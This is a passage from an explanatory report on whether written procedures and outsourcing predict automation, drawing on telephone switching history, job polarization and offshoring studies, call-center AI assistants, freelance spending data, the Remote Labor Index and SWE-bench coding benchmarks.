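To test whether dial service changed the rest of the business, Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when cities switched to dial, and matched these to census records. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the switch cut the number of telephone operators by nearly half. The companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, but fewer electricians. This is good evidence that automating one task changed many others, but weaker evidence that the need for those changes caused the delay.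 The claim about the delay rests mainly on company records and on the model.

AT&T had worked out most of the changes by 1919 but took another six decades to finish, and links within the business cannot explain that delay either. The size of the local market mattered most. A network of 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, while one of 45,000 has more than a billion, so manual switching became much harder as a city grew. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the sample had dial service for at least some telephone users, compared with 31% of cities ranked between 101 and 500 and 7% of those ranked lower. Within AT&T the big cities went first, though some small independent companies had adopted Strowger's machine early for rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock.

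Telephone operators in Norfolk and on Santa Catalina did much the same job, though those in big cities were more specialized. Any written description of the job would have applied to both places, yet Norfolk got dial service 59 years before Santa Catalina. Codification might help identify call switching as a task that machines would eventually take over, but it could not have explained the difference in timing.

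AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly cannot fully explain why it was slow to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation gave the company reasons to invest in equipment, which it could use to justify higher rates. They also point out that state-run telephone services took even longer to change from manual to automatic exchanges, from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. None of the three services had much competition, however, so a lack of competition may still be part of the explanation.

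A narrow, well-defined task can still be hard to automate. A written procedure describes what the worker does, but a forecaster also needs to know who depends on the result and what those people would have to change if a machine produced it. For example, when the US Internal Revenue Service began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it had to introduce taxpayer identification numbers, move work from branches to central offices and review its whole organization.

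### How routine work is, and how easily it can move

For the decades after 1990, the evidence comes from statistics on whole occupations. Economists wanted to know whether computers or workers abroad were replacing middle-wage workers in rich countries. To find out, they needed one score for how routine each occupation was and another for how easily a firm could move it abroad.

*Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) covers 16 Western European countries from 1993 to 2010. Its routineness score comes from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the American source that Autor, Levy and Murnane had used. A job scores higher if it requires finger dexterity or adherence to set limits, tolerances and standards, and lower if it requires planning, mathematics or the coordination of eye, hand and foot. The paper's offshorability score comes from professional coders, who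 judged from descriptions of people's work whether someone abroad could do it.

To check those judgments against real cases, Goos and colleagues went through 460 news reports of European companies moving work abroad between 2002 and 2008, and could identify the occupations in 415 of them. Across 21 occupations, the coders' score had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of cases, where 1 would be a perfect match. The score overlapped only partly with routineness, with a correlation of 0.46.

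In a 2011 version of the study, Goos and colleagues list the occupations where routineness and offshoring did not go together. Construction and driving scored as fairly routine, but companies rarely moved them abroad, because the building or the road is in a fixed place. Companies moved engineers' work abroad fairly often, even though it scored low on routineness.

Jensen and Kletzer (2010), in *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*, found something similar in the United States. They scored service occupations on features that make work easy to move, such as heavy use of information and little face-to-face contact with customers. Work with these features can still be hard to codify. The most movable group included 93% of employment in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 64% in office and administrative support. The most movable occupations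 also tended to have more graduates and higher pay.

Goos and his co-authors then tested which score better predicted the fall in hours worked. The figures below show how much faster or slower hours grew each year, in percent, in an occupation one standard deviation above average on each score. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Score | Both in one model | Each in its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Routineness | −1.064 (0.158) | −0.925 (0.129) |
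| Offshorability | +0.179 (0.187) | −0.401 (0.169) |

On its own, offshorability appears to predict decline. Once the model includes routineness, the effect of offshorability is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while routineness still predicts that hours will grow about 1% a year more slowly. (The two models also differ in some other details.) This is roughly the result one would expect if outsourcing gives early warning of automation because it shows which work has clear rules, since offshorability would then add no predictive information to a direct measure of routineness.

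That reading depends on the routineness score. As in Autor, Levy and Murnane's work, a high score does not mean that anyone had written the procedures down. The score can also change a great deal with the source. In the 2011 version, which used a newer American database, office clerks scored low on routineness. In the published version, which used the older dictionary, the model predicts that office clerks' share of all hours worked would fall by 3.6 percentage points, more than any other occupation's. It actually fell by 2.1 points. Two respectable measures therefore give different results for an occupation close to the center of any theory about codified work.

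Another objection is that the scores describe American jobs. *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019) points out that studies like this one have to assume that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country. Goos and his co-authors show that occupations rank similarly by pay and education across their 16 countries. This supports the assumption as far as skill is concerned, but clerks in Portugal and Norway could have similar schooling and still use computers very differently.

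### Why companies send routine work abroad

The coefficient on routineness may also partly reflect offshoring, because companies seem to prefer to offshore routine work. Oldenski (2010), in *The Task Composition of Offshoring by U.S. Multinationals*, used confidential government data on American companies to compare industries that rely on different kinds of task. She measured how much each foreign affiliate shipped back to the United States as a share of its parent company's sales. The expected share was 60% lower for an industry at the 75th percentile for problem-solving than for one at the 25th. The pattern was stronger in services than in manufacturing, and it strengthened between 1994 and 2004.

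Her explanation is that any task can run into problems that nobody specified in advance, and that headquarters can resolve them more cheaply than a foreign affiliate can. Suppose a task takes one hour at home at $30 an hour, and one and a half hours abroad at $10 an hour. An unforeseen problem adds one hour at home or ten hours abroad. If problems arise in 5% of cases, the average cost is $31.50 at home and $20 abroad, so the company moves the task abroad. If they arise in 30% of cases, the average cost is $39 at home and $45 abroad, so the task stays at home.

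This fits the account of a former consulting executive whom Oldenski interviewed. His firm had successfully offshored the work of looking up share prices and putting them into presentations, but a trial with more "strategic" work failed. But Oldenski's data cover only work that a company kept within its own affiliates and leave out contracts with independent suppliers, which are what most people mean by outsourcing. Her measures of routine work also mostly capture physical tasks, such as handling objects and operating machines.

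Ebenstein linked trade data to surveys of individual American workers and found that offshoring to low-wage countries was associated with falling wages in the United States, with the largest declines among workers who did routine tasks. Automation would have had a similar effect on those workers' pay, which is one reason economists find it so hard to separate the effects of offshoring and automation.

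If offshoring is a stage on the way to automation, machines should later have taken over the work that moved. None of these studies can show whether this happened. Goos and his co-authors, like Ebenstein, observe workers in the countries that the work left. Oldenski observes what the affiliates shipped home, which would not change if an affiliate replaced half its staff with machines. A proper test would follow the tasks to the places that received them and compare how quickly machines took over there with how quickly they did in similar workplaces that had not moved.

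The result of such a test is hard to guess, because offshoring might delay automation. A machine that could do the routine task in the example above for $25 would replace the American worker, who costs $31.50, but not the foreign worker, who costs $20. After sending the task abroad, the company would have reason to wait until the machine's price fell further. Written instructions could therefore make a task easier to automate but also easier to move abroad, which would postpone the automation.

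### Software that copied the clerk

Robotic process automation, which many companies adopted in the 2010s, is probably the earlier form of automation that most closely followed written procedures. It is software that operates ordinary office programs as a clerk would, by opening a form, copying a number from one field to another and pressing a button. Somebody has to specify every step in advance, including what to do if a field is empty.

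At the boot shop, such a program could open each refund request, look up the order date and issue the payment, using the same screens as the clerk. This avoids much of the trouble that AT&T had, because the software takes over the clerk's tasks without changing the customer database, the accounts or the rest of the business. However, the program depends on those screens and may stop working if somebody moves a button.

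Codification always comes before automation here because the software cannot run without written steps. But as with an AI agent, the shop may write those steps only after it has bought the software, which is too late to give advance warning of automation.

### Order without cause

Put side by side, the dates look like this:

| Work | Written procedure | Usable machine | Machine in use | Lead time to use |
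|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nautical Almanac* tables | 1767 | 1820, but unreliable for decades | About 1930 | About 160 years |
| Addition and subtraction in the style of de Prony | 1791 | 1820, but unreliable for decades | From the 1870s | About 80 years |
| AT&T call switching | Unknown; list of duties in 1917 | 1889, but not competitive until about 1917 | 1919 to 1978 | 2 to 61 years from the list |
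| Offshored office and factory work | Unknown | Varies | Varies | Unknown |

Human computing is the clearest case of codification coming first, but it is only limited evidence that codification helped cause the automation. De Prony's division of labor inspired Babbage, and the Difference Engine used the same method of differences as de Prony's workers, but it did not replace any workers. The machines that insurance companies and the *Almanac* eventually bought came from other inventors, and would presumably have arrived at about the same time without de Prony's division of labor. The stronger evidence about cause comes from the *Almanac* in 1930, where the machines were the reason for writing more detailed instructions.

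The telephone exchanges provide little evidence on whether codification came before automation, because the date of the operators' first written rules is missing. They do provide evidence on what led cities to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross compared hundreds of cities that had the same task and access to the same machine, and found that market size did much to determine which switched first. This doesn't rule out a role for codification, because it hardly varied between the cities and so its effect could not have shown up in the comparison.

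The European statistics don't show whether codification came before automation or caused it. Each occupation has one fixed routineness score for the whole period, so the data can't show when its work became codified or be used to measure a lead time. The scores, which measure something related to codification, did predict which occupations would shrink, and they were better predictors than offshorability. The causal link is most direct in robotic process automation, because the software follows the written steps.

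## Has outsourced work been the first to go to AI?

Before AI chatbots arrived, companies had already written scripts for their call center staff and, since the late 1990s, moved many of the jobs to India and the Philippines. If outsourced work is the first to go to AI, these jobs should be among the earliest. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, recalls a prediction by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that customer support would be "totally gone". The employment figures so far are much less clear. Companies' spending on freelancers has fallen more sharply, though AI may account for only part of the fall.

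### What call centers write down

A support agent at a large company usually has a script, a knowledge base with an article on each known problem, a list of categories for filing the case and a set of scores her manager uses to judge the result. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, which receives about 400,000 requests a day for help with orders. A customer first writes to a chatbot, which looks up the order and suggests a solution from a fixed set of actions. If that fails, a human agent can take over, and can search a library of ready-made replies by keyword and read the standard procedure for that kind of problem.

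This arrangement only partly fits the theory. The chatbot handles cases that a fixed list of actions can settle, but the cases that reach a person also have written procedures. Someone who knew only that Taobao had a procedure for late deliveries could not predict whether the chatbot or a person would end up handling them.

Performance scores are the most codified part of a call center agent's job. Call centers commonly track how long a chat takes, what share of problems the agent solves, and the "net promoter score", the percentage of customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. An agent can know her target scores without knowing how to reach them. At one company, managers often told slow agents to reduce their handling time. They were less likely to explain that asking more questions at the start would help, although many of the best agents did this.

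Gaps in the written material can also hold automation back. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* predicts that many contact centers will automate less than other forecasts have projected, because some will avoid using AI where a mistake could create a legal or financial liability and others will not have the necessary knowledge available. The centers avoiding liability may have excellent manuals, since regulated work often requires them, so a forecast based on codification could overestimate how much they will automate.

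### Learning from the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of AI in a call center, followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The customers were small businesses in the United States, but 89% of the agents worked elsewhere, mainly in the Philippines. Some worked for the software company and others for outside contractors.

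Between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT, the company gave many of them an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. During each chat, it suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. Only two people were available to train new users, and managers avoided sending a whole team to training at once, so colleagues doing the same job got the assistant in different months. The researchers could therefore compare how agents' work changed after they got the assistant with how it changed among agents still waiting for it.

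Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour, a gain of 0.30 on an average of 1.97. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and did slightly worse on problems solved and customer satisfaction. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months on the job as agents without it did after more than six.

The pattern of gains suggests that the assistant was passing on what the best agents knew. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, labeled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. Nobody had to write down how to calm a frustrated customer or when to stop asking questions and offer a diagnosis. Someone who had already mastered these skills would have little to gain from the tool.

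Two other results support this reading. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This improvement was clear among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but those who had mostly ignored them showed none. Among agents with the assistant, the messages of the least and most skilled also became more similar, rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means the same in meaning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since the topics of the conversations may also have changed.

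However, the assistant also gave agents links to the company's technical documentation. Some of the gain may have come from agents finding the right page faster, which would be a benefit of codified knowledge. The assistant reduced chat times most, by about 14%, for moderately rare problems, which agents might otherwise have had to look up. The outages can't show whether the links or the suggested replies helped, because an agent could remember an article as easily as a suggested phrase. To separate the two effects, the company would have had to give some agents only the links and others only the suggested replies.

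Even so, it would be hard to explain all of these results by the manual alone. The software learned at least some of the skills that the company had never codified. It learned them from recordings, which the company had in large numbers because thousands of people were doing the same job by chat. Standardizing the work mattered here mostly because it produced many examples to learn from.

At Taobao, Ni and colleagues randomly gave some agents a similar assistant, which diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution the agent could send. Chats became shorter and ratings rose, but customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. With the assistant, agents in the top fifth got lower ratings than similar agents without it, and more of their customers came back. Taobao's procedures were already fairly standard, which may be why better conversations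 did little to change whether problems were solved.

Neither company was trying to replace its agents with these assistants. The experiments show that AI could do part of a heavily outsourced job several years ago, but they cannot tell us whether companies then employed fewer people to do it.

### Fewer agents worldwide, more in the Philippines

The employment figures appear to contradict each other. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts the number of call-center workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, the number was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

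A month later, The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist JC Punongbayan, reported that the Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Its contact centers and other business process operations had added roughly 60,000 workers, for a total of 1.68 million. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that the industry's association forecasts another 3.6% growth in employment in 2026.

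The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in the latest count, according to official figures cited in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine.

| Source | Who is counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call-center workers worldwide | December 2023 to 2026 | −5.3% |
| Contact Center Pipeline | Customer service representatives in the United States | 2023 to latest count | −3.7% |
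| The Straits Times | Philippine contact centers and business process firms | 2025 | +3.7% |
| Nearshore Americas | The whole Philippine outsourcing industry | 2025 | +4.4% |

The two Philippine growth rates probably differ because they cover different groups. An increase of 60,000 to 1.68 million is 3.7%, so the lower figure seems to describe contact centers and business processes, while the higher one covers the whole industry, including software services. Other reports mix up the two groups. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*, quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying Philippine call-center employment nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. His data come from the same association, so the 2 million is probably a rounded-up total for the whole industry rather than call centers alone.

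All of these figures could be correct, since jobs can fall worldwide while rising in one country. Suppose a retailer receives a million customer messages a month and each agent handles 1,000, so it employs 500 agents in Ohio and 500 in Manila. It then buys an AI system that answers 20% of the messages by itself and lets each agent handle 15% more. The retailer now needs 800,000 / 1,150, or about 696 agents. If it keeps 100 in Ohio, it needs 596 in Manila. Employment has grown by 19% in Manila and fallen by 30% overall, although AI has changed the work in the same way in both places.

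The Swedish payments company Klarna may have outsourced work before giving it to AI. According to Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna's Quiet Second Leg*, Klarna moved 750 customer-service roles to outside contractors about six months before it announced, in early 2024, that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. Outsource Accelerator is a trade site for the outsourcing industry and has an interest in showing that AI and offshoring go together. If its account is accurate, outsourcing came first, as the theory predicts, but provided only about six months' warning. The similar numbers also do not prove that AI took over the same work Klarna had outsourced.

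Another explanation for the growth in the Philippines, from Slok, is that AI has made calls cheaper, so companies are buying more of them. This is the *Jevons paradox*, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines began to use it more efficiently. It could happen in call centers, but demand would have to rise a lot. After buying the AI system, the retailer would need about 1.44 million customer messages a month, 44% more than before, to keep all 1,000 of its agents busy.

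Slok also points out that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026. That is weak evidence about AI, because 2021 was a pandemic year and most Filipinos do not work in outsourcing. Revelio Labs provides a better comparison, between call centers and other office work in the same countries. In middle-income countries, employment in both grew together until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, call-center employment has stalled or declined while other office employment has kept growing.

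That comparison is the best support in these figures for the idea that AI reaches codified, outsourced work first. But it shows only that the timing matches, and companies had other reasons to change their plans. For example, American politicians have proposed laws to discourage the use of foreign call centers, and these proposals could lead clients to postpone hiring abroad even before any law takes effect.

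The Philippine growth may also be weaker than it looks. In 2022 the industry's association set a target of 2.5 million workers by 2028. It now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, and the low end of that range is below the 2025 level. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects ambitious expectations, since reaching the old target from the 2025 level would have required growth of about 9.6% a year. But employment has been growing more slowly than revenue, which Nearshore Americas attributes largely to automation and to clients who pay for results instead of hours.

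Some Filipino workers may also have no work while formally still employed. Philippine law lets an employer put staff on "floating status" for up to six months without dismissing them. Former employees of the American company TTEC allege that it put at least 1,500 call-center workers on this status after the telecommunications company Verizon ended a contract. American figures can also miss job cuts. Contact Center Pipeline puts turnover in US contact centers at 30 to 45% a year, so a company could shrink its support staff by a tenth without laying off anyone.

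According to Revelio, the worldwide decline started in high-income countries, which counts against the expectation that offshored jobs would go first. The reason may be that cheap foreign labor delays automation. The difference in pay is large. Rogelberg reports that American call-center workers earn about $2,866 a month on average, while Filipino ones earn between $243 and $1,948.

None of these figures show whether outsourced support jobs went to AI sooner than similar jobs kept in-house. Many American call centers belong to outside contractors, so a job's location doesn't reliably show whether it is outsourced. A direct test would compare staff and contractors who handle the same kind of call for the same company, and record which group's calls went to AI first.

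### What companies stopped buying from freelancers

Freelance work should be even easier for a company to hand to AI. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* gives two reasons. A company can let a freelancer's contract expire without severance pay or a dismissal process, and freelancers usually sell a well-defined task, such as a logo or a blog post, that requires little knowledge of the company. Only the second reason concerns codification. The first is closer to the argument that a company would rather change its supplier than reorganize its staff.

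Ramp sells company payment cards and software for paying bills. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp's records of customer spending to follow companies that had paid for freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in both of the first two quarters of 2022. The marketplaces' share of these companies' total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies had stopped using the marketplaces.

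These totals do not show that AI replaced the freelancers, so Stevens also made a *difference-in-differences* comparison. This method compares the change in a group that an event should affect strongly with the change in a group that it should affect weakly. The event was the release of ChatGPT. Stevens assumed that it mattered most to the companies that had spent the largest share of their money on freelancers in the second quarter of 2022. In simplified notation, the model is

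*s<sub>it</sub>* = *α<sub>i</sub>* + *γ<sub>t</sub>* + *δ<sub>t</sub>E<sub>i</sub>* + error

where *s<sub>it</sub>* is the share of company *i*'s spending that goes to freelancers in quarter *t*, *α<sub>i</sub>* is the company's usual level, *γ<sub>t</sub>* is any change in that quarter that all companies have in common, and *E<sub>i</sub>* is how heavily the company used freelancers in 2022. The result of interest is *δ<sub>t</sub>*, the additional change among heavy users. Stevens then ran the same model for spending on AI.

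The following invented figures show how the calculation works for one heavy user and one light user.

| Share of company's spending | Early 2022 | Late 2025 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user, on freelancers | 20% | 4% | −16 |
| Light user, on freelancers | 1% | 0.5% | −0.5 |
| Heavy user, on AI | 0% | 3% | +3 |
| Light user, on AI | 0% | 2.5% | +2.5 |

The heavy user cut its freelance spending by 15.5 points more than the light user did, and raised its AI spending by 0.5 points more. That is about three extra cents on AI for each extra dollar cut from freelancing.

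Stevens also found a figure of three cents of added AI spending per dollar cut from freelance spending at the companies that had used freelancers most. The figure for the next group was 30 cents, and he thinks the truth probably lies between the two. The paper's numbers are not fully consistent. It reports that the heaviest users cut freelance spending by 15 points and raised AI spending by 0.8 points relative to the lightest users, which would be about five cents per dollar. It also describes the saving as 20- to 25-fold, which implies four or five cents.

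None of these figures measures what it costs to have AI do a freelancer's job. The calculation removes AI spending common to heavy and light users, which in the invented example is 2.5 of the heavy user's 3 points. In Ramp's totals, AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell. Most of that money must have paid for something other than replacing freelancers, but payment records don't show which part. Stevens also could not identify spending on AI from Google or Microsoft, or the cost of any engineers a company hired to make the AI useful.

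The choice of companies is a more serious problem. Every company in the sample was using freelancers in early 2022. Some were probably in the middle of a single project, such as a new website, and would have stopped paying when it was finished. The sample excludes companies that began using freelancers in 2023, so their spending doesn't offset the drop. Spending would therefore have fallen somewhat even without ChatGPT, and it would have fallen most among the heaviest users, because a company in the middle of a big project looks like a heavy user.

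The comparison with light users does not remove the effect of a general decline in freelancing either. Companies relied on remote freelancers more than usual during the pandemic, and some of that demand was bound to fade. If every company halved its use of freelancers for this reason alone, the heavy user in the example would go from 20% to 10% and the light user from 1% to 0.5%. The heavy user's drop would be 9.5 points larger, and that difference would appear in the model as an effect of AI.

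The data show some sign of this, as the heaviest users were already spending less on freelancers in early 2022 than in late 2021, well before ChatGPT. Stevens acknowledges this and replies that the later fall was much larger and lasted. The timing also fits ChatGPT's release only loosely. The paper dates ChatGPT to October 2022, although it came out on November 30, and counts the third quarter of that year as the start of its effect. Total spending on the marketplaces did not begin to shrink until about the third quarter of 2024. Before then, the marketplaces' share of company spending was falling mainly because the companies were spending more on other things.

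Comparing different kinds of work on the same freelance platform avoids much of this problem, since the end of the pandemic should have affected translators and programmers roughly similarly. Stevens reports that Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, who made this comparison in a 2025 study of job postings, found large declines after ChatGPT's release in postings for the tasks most exposed to AI, such as writing, coding and making images. Another study in his review found that demand fell by 20 to 50% for skills that AI can replace, including writing and translation, but held steady or rose for building chatbots and programming machine-learning systems.

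These studies make it much more likely that AI caused part of the fall in Ramp's data. They are also evidence against using outsourcing to predict which tasks AI will take over. Clients bought translations and chatbots on the same platforms, from the same kind of worker, under similar contracts, so a prediction based on outsourcing would have been right about translations but, so far, wrong about chatbots. Codification might be a better predictor if translation is the better specified task. A translation client hands over the whole text, whereas someone who orders a chatbot may not know what she wants until she has tried one. But the difference could equally be due to AI creating new demand for chatbots.

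### The same projects, thirteen months apart

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested directly whether AI could do work that freelancers had been paid for. They bought finished work from freelancers, most of whom they found on Upwork, and added some digital work they found online, with its makers' permission. The final 240 projects include animations, architectural plans, video games and data analyses. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. Half of the projects took more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

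An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work without asking questions. Three people then compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3% in November 2026. The index scores agents on 230 of its projects, so the number passed rose from about six to about 95 in thirteen months.

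The AI changed in that time, but the briefs became no clearer. Most of the projects were work that freelancers had done before the first test, and all of them already had a written brief. Scores also varied by model on the same date. Anthropic's table gives about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, half the score of Fable 5.2. In October 2025, knowing which projects clients had outsourced would not have helped a forecaster much in predicting which ones AI would do next. Outsourced work made up most of the 89 or so projects that AI learned to do in the following thirteen months, and most of the 135 that it still could not do.

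The early failures also suggest that vague instructions were not the main obstacle. Of the work that AI agents delivered in the first test, 36% was incomplete and 18% included damaged or unusable files. In one typical failure, the agent could not meet an explicit requirement for an eight-minute video and delivered one that lasted eight seconds. Price was not the obstacle either, since an attempt cost an average of $2.34, compared with $633 for the professional's work.

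In another respect, the projects were less codified than they look. Mazeika and colleagues first tried to judge the work with detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked judges for an overall opinion instead. The judges agreed with one another 94% of the time, although agreement was probably easy while most of the AI's work had obvious faults. A client can buy a good logo from a stranger without being able to write down what makes it good. An outsourced project may therefore have clear instructions for what to deliver but no written standard for how good it has to be.

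The index does not show how long each kind of work was outsourced before AI could do it. Where the researchers know when a professional finished a project, it was usually within the previous five years. But companies were paying outside designers for logos long before Upwork existed, so the date of one project is weak evidence of when that kind of work was first outsourced, or of how long AI took to catch up. The projects that AI still cannot do have no end date, and leaving them out would make the average lead time look shorter than it is.

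The index score also depends on which projects were included. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, and work whose quality takes time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results. A written brief covers these kinds of freelance work least well, and a high score on the index would not mean that AI could do them. The researchers also left out most kinds of writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have revealed little about progress.

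That last exclusion may help explain why companies had cut their freelance spending so much by the autumn of 2025, when the best agent could complete only one project in forty. Some of the lost work was probably the writing that the index omits. Companies may also have had employees do freelancers' tasks with AI's help, which requires much less capable AI than handing over a whole project. If so, much of this work went first from freelancers to employees using AI, much as the *Nautical Almanac*'s calculations came back in-house when the adding machines arrived.

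The index could support a better test of codification than any of the employment figures. Researchers could ask people who don't know which projects AI had passed to rate how much of each project a competent newcomer could complete from its brief. They could then compare projects of similar length and type to see whether AI completed those with the fullest briefs first. If all the projects had been outsourced, outsourcing could not explain any difference they found.

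## Why did AI take up coding so early?

Coding was among the first kinds of office work in which AI did a large share of the job. This fits the idea that codified work is automated early, since few occupations had written down so much of their work beforehand. But coding could also have come early because programmers had tests that checked their work automatically, because they had published huge amounts of code, or because many of them worked at the companies building AI. Each explanation leads to a different forecast for other work.

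### One bug, from ticket to fix

Software teams keep records mainly so that they can work on the same code without confusion. Version-control programs, which date from the 1970s, save every change along with who made it and when. *Issue tickets* describe bugs and requests. A developer submits a fix as a *pull request*, which colleagues review before merging it into the main code. Larger projects usually also have a style guide, documentation and automated tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one.

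OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a small bug from Django, a popular framework for building websites. Somebody reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. Django compared each name with a pattern ending in `$`. In Python, `$` matches the end of a text and also the position just before a final newline, so "alice" followed by a newline passed. The developers fixed the bug by changing two lines, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end.

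| Record | In the Django bug | What an AI system can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue ticket | The report about newlines | A task description |
| Version history | The code before the fix, and the two changed lines | A starting point, and an example of a correct answer to train on |
| Automated tests | A name ending in a newline, which Django should reject | A check on the result |
| Code review | A colleague's approval or objections | Examples of what experienced developers object to |
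| Style guide and documentation | Django's rules for contributors and its manual | Background that the ticket leaves out |

Django's developers kept these records for one another, years before AI agents could use them. This makes software a better test of codification as a leading indicator than agent skills or context files (which describe how a project works for a coding agent), because people write those when they already plan to hand the work to AI.

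### From old tickets to graded tasks

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned such records into a test for AI. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that developers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the fixes that made at least one failing test pass. This left only 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in forty, even though they had chosen popular projects partly for their good tests and clear guidelines.

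The AI system receives the ticket (195 words on average) and the code from before the fix (438,000 lines on average), but not the tests. To solve the task, it must make the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed, a median of 51. A system could therefore get full credit for fixing the Django bug in a way that no Django developer had thought of.

In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had judged fair.

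Some of that rise came from memorized solutions. Given only the Django task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the ticket and the two-line fix, which must have been in its training data. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the ticket, so a correct fix that used another name failed. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommends a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025), built from 41 projects.

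AI developers can also use graded tasks to train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and the training makes the successful kind more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of this work, describes rewards that come from compiling code, running it and measuring how much of it the tests cover. In one common method, the reward depends on how an attempt compares with others at the same task. In simplified form,

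*A<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − *r̄*

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if attempt *i* passes the tests and 0 if it fails, *r̄* is the average over all the attempts, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the training encourages attempt *i*. If a model tries the Django bug eight times and succeeds three times, *r̄* is 0.375. The training then encourages each successful attempt by 0.625 and discourages each failure by 0.375. If all eight attempts fail, every *A<sub>i</sub>* is zero and the model learns nothing.

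Nobody has to read the eight attempts, so the method works on a large scale. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) released 4,723 tasks of this kind for training, and *DeNovoSWE* (2026) lists several other collections that researchers have built from public projects.

### How much code AI writes

The 2026 figures run from 10% to over 80%, largely because they measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the share of the company's merged code that its Claude models wrote, and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives a similar figure for Google. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports a count by GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, of pull requests that began as an AI agent's draft. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* is based on a survey in which developers at more than 500 organizations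 estimated AI's share. AI World (2026) searched a million repositories of critical open-source software for pull requests that name an AI agent as co-author.

| Source | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Semafor, on Google | 50%, autumn 2025 | 75%, April 2026 |
| EconoTimes, on GitHub | 17%, March 2026 | Over 40%, September 2026 |
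| DX | About 30%, late 2025 | About 30%, early 2026 |
| AI World | 2%, October 2025 | 10%, May 2026 |

Each measure can mislead. A person may rewrite most of a pull request that an agent started, and a search for co-authors misses AI code that developers did not label. Averages can also hide large differences within a company. When Anthropic's chief executive said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of its teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide average was closer to 50%. The highest figures come from AI companies, which have the best access to the tools and a reason to advertise them. Still, AI World's figure, the lowest of the five, grew fivefold in seven months.

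### Documentation or automatic checking?

Software's written record might explain why AI took up coding before other kinds of work, but it cannot by itself explain why this happened in 2025 and 2026 rather than earlier. Nearly all of that record, including the tests, already existed in 2023, when the best model solved 2% of SWE-bench.

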